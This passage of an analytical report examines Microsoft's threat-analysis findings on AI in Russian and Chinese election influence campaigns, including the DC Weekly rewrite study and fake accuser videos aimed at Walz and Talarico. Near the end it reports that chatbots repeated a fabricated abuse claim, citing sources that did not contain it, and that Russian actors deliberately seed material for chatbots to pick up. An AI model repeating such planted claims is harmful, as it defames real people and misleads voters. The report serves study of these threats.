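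Wack and colleagues had downloaded almost the whole site before its exposure in December 2023, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November. After the switch, daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The operators had cut back sharply in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline, which keeps the figure from being inflated. The average score on a measure of how many topics an article touches also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers call this almost double, though it is closer to one and a half times.

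To test persuasion, they showed a sample of Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and analyzed the responses of 880 people. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

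The study covers only one website, and the operators may have changed their staff or budget when they changed their software. The researchers could not observe costs directly. The comparison is also odd because people at established partisan outlets wrote the older articles. AI rewriting matched this professional copy, but the study contains no evidence that it was more persuasive. The study also did not measure how many people read the site.

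It does change how MTAC's comparison looks, because the operation that supplied the best examples of old techniques beating AI was itself using AI, in a part of the work that view counts don't measure. The everyday AI articles made DC Weekly resemble a real newspaper, which gave the fabricated stories a respectable-looking outlet. One of those stories, which falsely claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress. In April 2024 Microsoft named DC Weekly as one of Storm-1516's outlets but did not mention its AI articles. According to FDD, John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, went on to build more than 160 fake websites for the network using tools such as ChatGPT and DALL-E 3.

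Lower costs may also matter by letting in new operators. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of the detection firm Alethea said that generative AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell such services.

### The Walz video

The hardest case for Microsoft's comparison is a four-minute video posted on X on 16 October 2024, a week before the company's last election report. In it, a man calling himself Matthew Metro said that Tim Walz had sexually assaulted him in 1997, when Walz taught at his school in Minnesota. The video had nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours. AFP's *Tim Walz targeted by unfounded sexual abuse claim* (2024) reports "millions of engagements" for one post of the video, which probably means views. The real Matthew Metro told The Washington Post that he was not the man in the video and that no assault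 had happened.

The evidence for a Russian origin is fairly good. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team first exposed Storm-1516, told AFP that the first website to push the video resembled the group's other sites. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) attributed the fabricated claims to Russian actors based on new intelligence. Microsoft had moderate confidence that Storm-1516 was responsible.

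Researchers disagreed about how the video was made. Payne (2024), in *AI-Generated Video Does NOT Provide Authentic Claim About Purported Sexual Assault Allegation*, a fact-check for Lead Stories, called it AI-generated because several detection tools had flagged it. Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, asked two specialists. Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI in Wellington, thought it was probably a deepfake because the man's upper and lower teeth sometimes merged and his eyebrows rose at moments that didn't fit his speech. Hany Farid of Berkeley ran separate models on the voice, face and lip movements. He found minor signs of AI in the audio and none in the face or lips, and thought it more likely that one person was impersonating another. AFP's experts also disagreed. Matthew Stamm found some evidence of a deepfake but warned that it was not conclusive, while Siwei Lyu found no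 strong proof of AI and suspected a real person playing a part.

The government's descriptions don't establish whether the video used AI or an impersonator. AP (2024) quoted an intelligence official on "several indications" of manipulation but did not specify the kind. Michigan Public (2024) reported that an official placed the video among Russia's "staged direct-to-camera videos". An impersonator seems somewhat more likely, given Farid's results and Storm-1516's habit of hiring performers. But the clip's low resolution would have hidden some traces of AI, as Lensen pointed out.

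If AI did make the Matthew Metro video, an AI video had at least fifty times the views of the Harris deepfake and was in the same range as the biggest staged videos. Microsoft's October claim that older techniques had "much more impact and reach" would be very hard to defend, and the same report would contain the counterexample. Its April claim that AI content rarely travelled far would still hold, since this would be only one success. The video would also fit several of MTAC's five conditions. Almost nobody knew what Metro looked like or how he spoke. The fake included real material, such as his 1997 yearbook photograph, and it appeared in the tense last weeks of a campaign.

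Even so, AI may not have been the reason for the Metro video's success. Storm-1516 had already got millions of views with a hired performer and a lurid accusation. An actor playing Metro might have reached the same people, in which case AI only spared the group the trouble of finding one. Some AI content did spread widely, but AI may still have made little difference to how far it spread, and MTAC's figures cannot separate AI's effect from the content's overall reach.

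### The limits Microsoft set

Microsoft's best reply to these objections is that it claimed only what it had seen. It limited the April comparison to synthetic videos that its analysts had "observed and assessed", and it qualified the October one with "to date". In April it also warned that any sophisticated deepfake in November would probably be made with a tool not yet on the market. Taken literally, these statements don't depend on what MTAC failed to detect, and Microsoft made no promise in them about later models.

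The reply is good but doesn't cover MTAC's April forecast that the simplest manipulations would probably have the most impact in the coming election. A forecast needs a reason to expect the pattern to continue. MTAC's reasons were that audiences had mostly been sharing simple forgeries, and that fully synthetic videos of leaders were unconvincing and often quickly debunked. Judged by reach, the forecast seems to have held in 2024, unless the Walz video was synthetic.

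Those reasons were not grounds for expecting the makers of staged videos to keep hiring actors. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026) reports that MTAC recorded more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026, over ten a day. It says that making a convincing video of a supposed whistleblower no longer required an actor or a director.

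## How the reports were used in the debate over AI and elections

The AI section of Microsoft's April 2024 East Asia report was headed "AI surges (but fails to sway)", so both people worried about AI's effect on elections and people who found the worry excessive could cite it in support. Journalists mostly emphasized the surge in AI use rather than its failure to sway people.

### Coverage of the East Asia report

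The order of Microsoft's announcement may have influenced press coverage. The announcement opened with China's use of fake accounts to find out what divides American voters, then described the growth in China's AI content. A news-service story in Hong Kong Free Press followed the same order and didn't mention the lack of evidence that anyone had changed their mind until its seventh paragraph.

Other outlets described Taiwan's election as a rehearsal. Taipei Times' *China practiced in Taiwan to disrupt elections* made the claim in its headline, but also reported Microsoft's view that the AI content had so far had little effect. AI News (2024) wrote that Microsoft had cited China's recent "dry run", quoting the phrase as though it were the company's own. Calling the election a rehearsal implies that China was mainly preparing for other elections. Microsoft's forecast, as quoted by Taipei Times,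 was weaker. The company expected China to "at a minimum" make and spread AI content that served its interests during the elections in India, South Korea and the United States. A state can use the same methods in several elections without treating the first as practice, and Taiwan was itself an important target for Beijing.

Some outlets also strengthened the claim that Taiwan was the first case. Microsoft had written that this was the first time its threat intelligence team had "witnessed" a state using AI content to try to influence a foreign election. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* quoted that sentence, but AI News called it the first documented attempt by any state. Microsoft's statement covered only cases that its analysts had seen and attributed. If a state was behind the fake Slovak recording of September 2023, for example, Taiwan's election wasn't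 the first.

CyberScoop also pointed out that Microsoft had not called AI a game-changer for disinformation. Techdirt's *Microsoft warns that China wants to use AI to disrupt elections* (2024) was more sceptical. It complained that Microsoft was warning about future elections while basically ignoring China's failure to get the result it wanted in Taiwan. This is a little unfair, because one of the report's headings includes the words "fails to sway". Lai's victory is also weaker evidence than Techdirt suggested, because China's campaign could have shifted some votes without defeating him.

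### The case that the fear was exaggerated

After the US election, two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, made the best-known version of the sceptical argument in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024). They reviewed WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections and found that in half of the cases nobody had meant to deceive. For the other half, they estimated that similar content would usually have cost little to make without AI, often a few hundred dollars for an editor or a voice actor. They thought misinformation spreads because people want it, and that if people mostly share what fits their existing views, a larger or more realistic supply won't change much.

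Other counts from that year were also low. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated around major elections. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 AI fakes that went viral during the UK general election campaign, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.

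Like MTAC's log, all of these counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends less on counting, because if a hired actor can do the same job for a few hundred dollars, the deepfakes nobody noticed were probably replaceable too. MTAC's evidence fits this argument well, especially the success of staged videos as unconvincing as the one with the park ranger.

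The cost argument is stronger for single items than for large numbers of them. At $300 each, the thousand or more videos that MTAC reportedly counted in early 2026 would have cost Storm-1516 at least $300,000 in three months. A state could afford that, but it would also have had to find the performers, direct them and keep them quiet.

### The case that 2024 was too early to judge

The opposing view is that AI content did badly in 2024 because the tools were poor. Viewers could spot many of the fakes and operators still needed people to run the accounts, but both could change. Microsoft also took this view, writing in its East Asia report that China's experiments with memes, video and audio would continue and "may prove effective down the line".

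The two positions are less opposed than they look. Kapoor and Narayanan were mostly arguing about what limits the spread of false stories, while the people who expected worse were arguing about what the technology would be able to do. They disagree about whether better technology eases the main limit on that spread. Better models help operators a great deal if they lack convincing fakes, but only a little if they lack an audience, unless AI can also find them an audience.

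By autumn 2026 there was some evidence that AI could help foreign influence campaigns get their material published. Drozdiak reports OpenAI's finding that Iranian actors had used AI to refine articles and their pitches to editors, and that a dozen online news outlets around the world had published the articles. Storm-2035 does not seem to have achieved anything similar with its fake news sites in 2024. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, told Drozdiak that his main concern was how easily AI agents could now run a whole campaign, including reconnaissance and distribution.

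### What Microsoft asked for and what it sells

Microsoft also called for new laws. In November 2023, in the same week as MTAC's first election report, Smith and Hutson endorsed a US Senate bill against deceptive AI content about candidates. In July 2024, Smith asked Congress for a "deepfake fraud statute". The endorsement came before MTAC had recorded the Taiwanese cases, so it can't have been based on them.

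MTAC's later findings give election deepfake laws only modest support. The most successful Russian videos of 2024 mostly used performers, and a law that applies only to AI content would not cover those. It would also be hard to enforce against an operator in Moscow, although it might give platforms a clearer reason to remove a fake. The arguments for deepfake laws are stronger outside elections, chiefly for fraud and sexual abuse.

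Microsoft (2025) again called for regulation in a summary, written for governments, of its annual review of security threats, the 2025 Digital Defense Report. It argued that governments "must act now through regulations", citing the case of a criminal network that used stolen access to AI services to make abusive images, not an election campaign. Microsoft also described "defending AI with AI" as a strategic advantage, and it sells the tools for doing so.

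Microsoft sells both AI and security products, so it had reasons both to play down and to emphasize the threat AI posed to elections. Those interests are a reason for caution about how Microsoft presents its findings, but not a good reason to dismiss the 2024 finding, because US intelligence agencies and academics with no AI to sell reached similar conclusions.

MTAC's own web page, as it stood in March 2026, gave AI more prominence than the reports did. Microsoft summarised the first election report there as "How AI and deepfakes shaped 2024 election threats", although that report had only one paragraph on generative AI. The page described the last report, of October 2024, as being about "AI-driven influence ops". In that report, MTAC had rated older techniques well above AI content, so a reader who saw only the page would get nearly the opposite impression.

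When Microsoft released the October report, Clint Watts also said more broadly, in a statement carried by SHOOTonline, that foreign actors' ability to spread deceptive content quickly "can significantly impact public perception and electoral outcomes". The claim may be true, but he supported it with history rather than anything MTAC had measured.

### How the forecasts fared

MTAC's forecasts from 2024 are hard to mark, because several were so cautious that they could hardly fail.

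| Forecast in April 2024 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| China would at least make and spread AI content around the Indian, South Korean and US elections | True of the United States, where Chinese actors were already doing it |
| China's AI content might become effective later | No date, so nothing could refute it; the best later example of AI content that spread widely is Russian |
| The simplest manipulations would have the most impact in November | Seems right for reach, unless AI made the Walz video |
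| Any sophisticated deepfake in November would probably come from a tool not yet on the market | Nobody has shown which tool, if any, made the Walz video |

A better test is whether states went on to use more AI, and whether it worked. The 2025 Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2025) charts the AI content that MTAC's analysts attributed to states each month from January 2023 to July 2025, under a title that includes the phrase "rapid growth". The text beside the chart gives no monthly figures, and journalists reported different increases. AP reported that the monthly count more than doubled in a year, to over 200, while Zhou (2025), in *Sharp Increase in Ai-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*, reported that it more than quadrupled.

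Both can be true, since any number that quadruples also more than doubles. But Zhou's wording implies only about 50 items in July 2024, while AP's allows up to about 100. If the lower figure is right, MTAC had even less AI content to judge the technique by in 2024.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Microsoft counted "assessed" samples, so the number would also go up if analysts examined more material or got better at recognising AI. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which announced the report, also dates the increase to the previous six months, which would place most of it after the US presidential election.

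A larger number of items does not show how many people watched them. MTAC wrote in the 2025 report that combining AI with older hacking and recruitment methods had made operations "more effective", but gave no figures for views or deception. The report also described a scoring system for impact, which MTAC's 2024 election reports had lacked. The score covers the potential stakes of the content, its reach, and how long it persists across platforms and audiences. A fake about a nuclear accident might score high even if few people saw it, so the scores can't be compared directly with the "little impact" of 2024.

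In that report, MTAC also described "AI-first actors", groups that rely on AI for most of what they make, and wrote that they were moving "from spectacle to saturation". They were publishing so much synthetic material that audiences would stop caring and detection systems would struggle to keep up, rather than trying to produce one deepfake that would fool everybody. The debate in 2024 was largely about that kind of deepfake. If MTAC is right about saturation, measuring how far each fake spread will miss much of what these groups are trying to do.

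The next edition, Microsoft (2026), covered July 2025 to June 2026, so its coverage ended before the main midterm campaign. Its ten main takeaways are mostly about hacking and contain no new count of states' AI content. In the takeaway closest to influence operations, Microsoft warned that synthetic content "erodes confidence in digital communications". It explained that people may become easier to manipulate and less willing to believe legitimate sources. The second harm doesn't require any particular fake to succeed, and nothing in the 2024 reports would have detected it.

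### The Talarico video

James Talarico, a former schoolteacher, was the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas in 2026. On 20 October, the day after early voting began there, an account on X posted a video in which a man claiming to be one of his former students accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Jessica Brandt described the video as likely AI-generated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The network-analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516.

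The video used the identity of a real person, Zyon Lewis. He said he was not the man in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Storm-1516 had probably done the same to Matthew Metro two years earlier, with a similar accusation against Tim Walz.

The two videos come close to the missing experiment, in which one network spreads the same story with and without AI, but the comparison is far from fair. The Walz video had about six times as many views in its first day as the Talarico video. But Walz was running for vice president, which would attract more attention than a Senate race, and X cut the Talarico video's run short by suspending the account. On this evidence, the newer tools didn't get Storm-1516 a bigger audience. They may have saved it from having to find an actor, which is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan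 would predict. The Talarico video still drew far more views than the Harris deepfake, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI videos attract few viewers.

The events that followed fit the sceptical argument less well. NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of Google's search results, citing sources that did not mention it. Neither company answered NewsGuard's questions.

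Brandt says a new accusation creates a "data void", a period when plenty of material makes the claim and almost nothing reliable rebuts it. A chatbot that searches the web during that period finds mainly the claim. Brandt thought Storm-1516 might have benefited from this only by accident, but other Russian actors have deliberately targeted chatbots. Drozdiak cites a July 2026 study by CASM Technology, a British research company, in which chatbots treated falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries.

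Sceptics had argued that how content is distributed matters more than the tool used to make it. That was a good reason to discount AI in 2024, when it was mostly used to make content. The argument is weaker if chatbots also distribute the content, since a reader may trust an answer from Copilot more than a post by an unknown account. NewsGuard's test showed that the chatbots would repeat the claim, but nobody has published how many users asked about Talarico that day.

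The episode also differed from those in MTAC's reports because a Microsoft product was passing on the story, which came from an actor that the company's analysts had been tracking since at least April 2024. Five weeks earlier, in September 2026, Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms and acknowledged that election information "changes quickly" and can lack essential context.

The Senate race result can't show whether the video changed any votes. Some Texans had voted before it appeared. The 850,000 viewers could have been anywhere in the world, and those who believed the accusation may already have opposed Talarico. He also faced other AI content, much of it from Americans. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) described AI-generated attack ads from a conservative nonprofit in June. A week before the student video, Lead Stories' *Image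 Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) debunked another AI fake about him. Isolating the video's effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see it.

### Who was watching in 2026

The public had less official information about such campaigns in 2026 than in 2024. The Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had once directed, saying their work curtailed free speech. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, reported that states and companies were getting less federal help before the vote. The White House was still concerned about foreign interference. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, Trump gave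 a televised address in July accusing China of trying to influence the 2020 election.

In 2024, ODNI published regular updates before the vote. In October 2026, the intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified assessment, which the public heard about from two senior Democrats. Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that, according to the two lawmakers, Russia was trying to damage their party and voters' confidence, China, Iran and North Korea were running their own influence efforts, and no country was trying to tamper with votes. The lawmakers have an obvious interest in the claim about Russia, and outsiders can't check their summary against the document.

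That left more of the public record to companies and research groups. Tisler (2026) drew on their threat reports to describe how foreign tactics were changing in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, a Brennan Center for Justice analysis. By July 2024, MTAC had published two reports on that year's US election. In July 2026, less than four months before the midterms, the latest post under Watts's name on Microsoft's policy blog was still from 23 October 2024.
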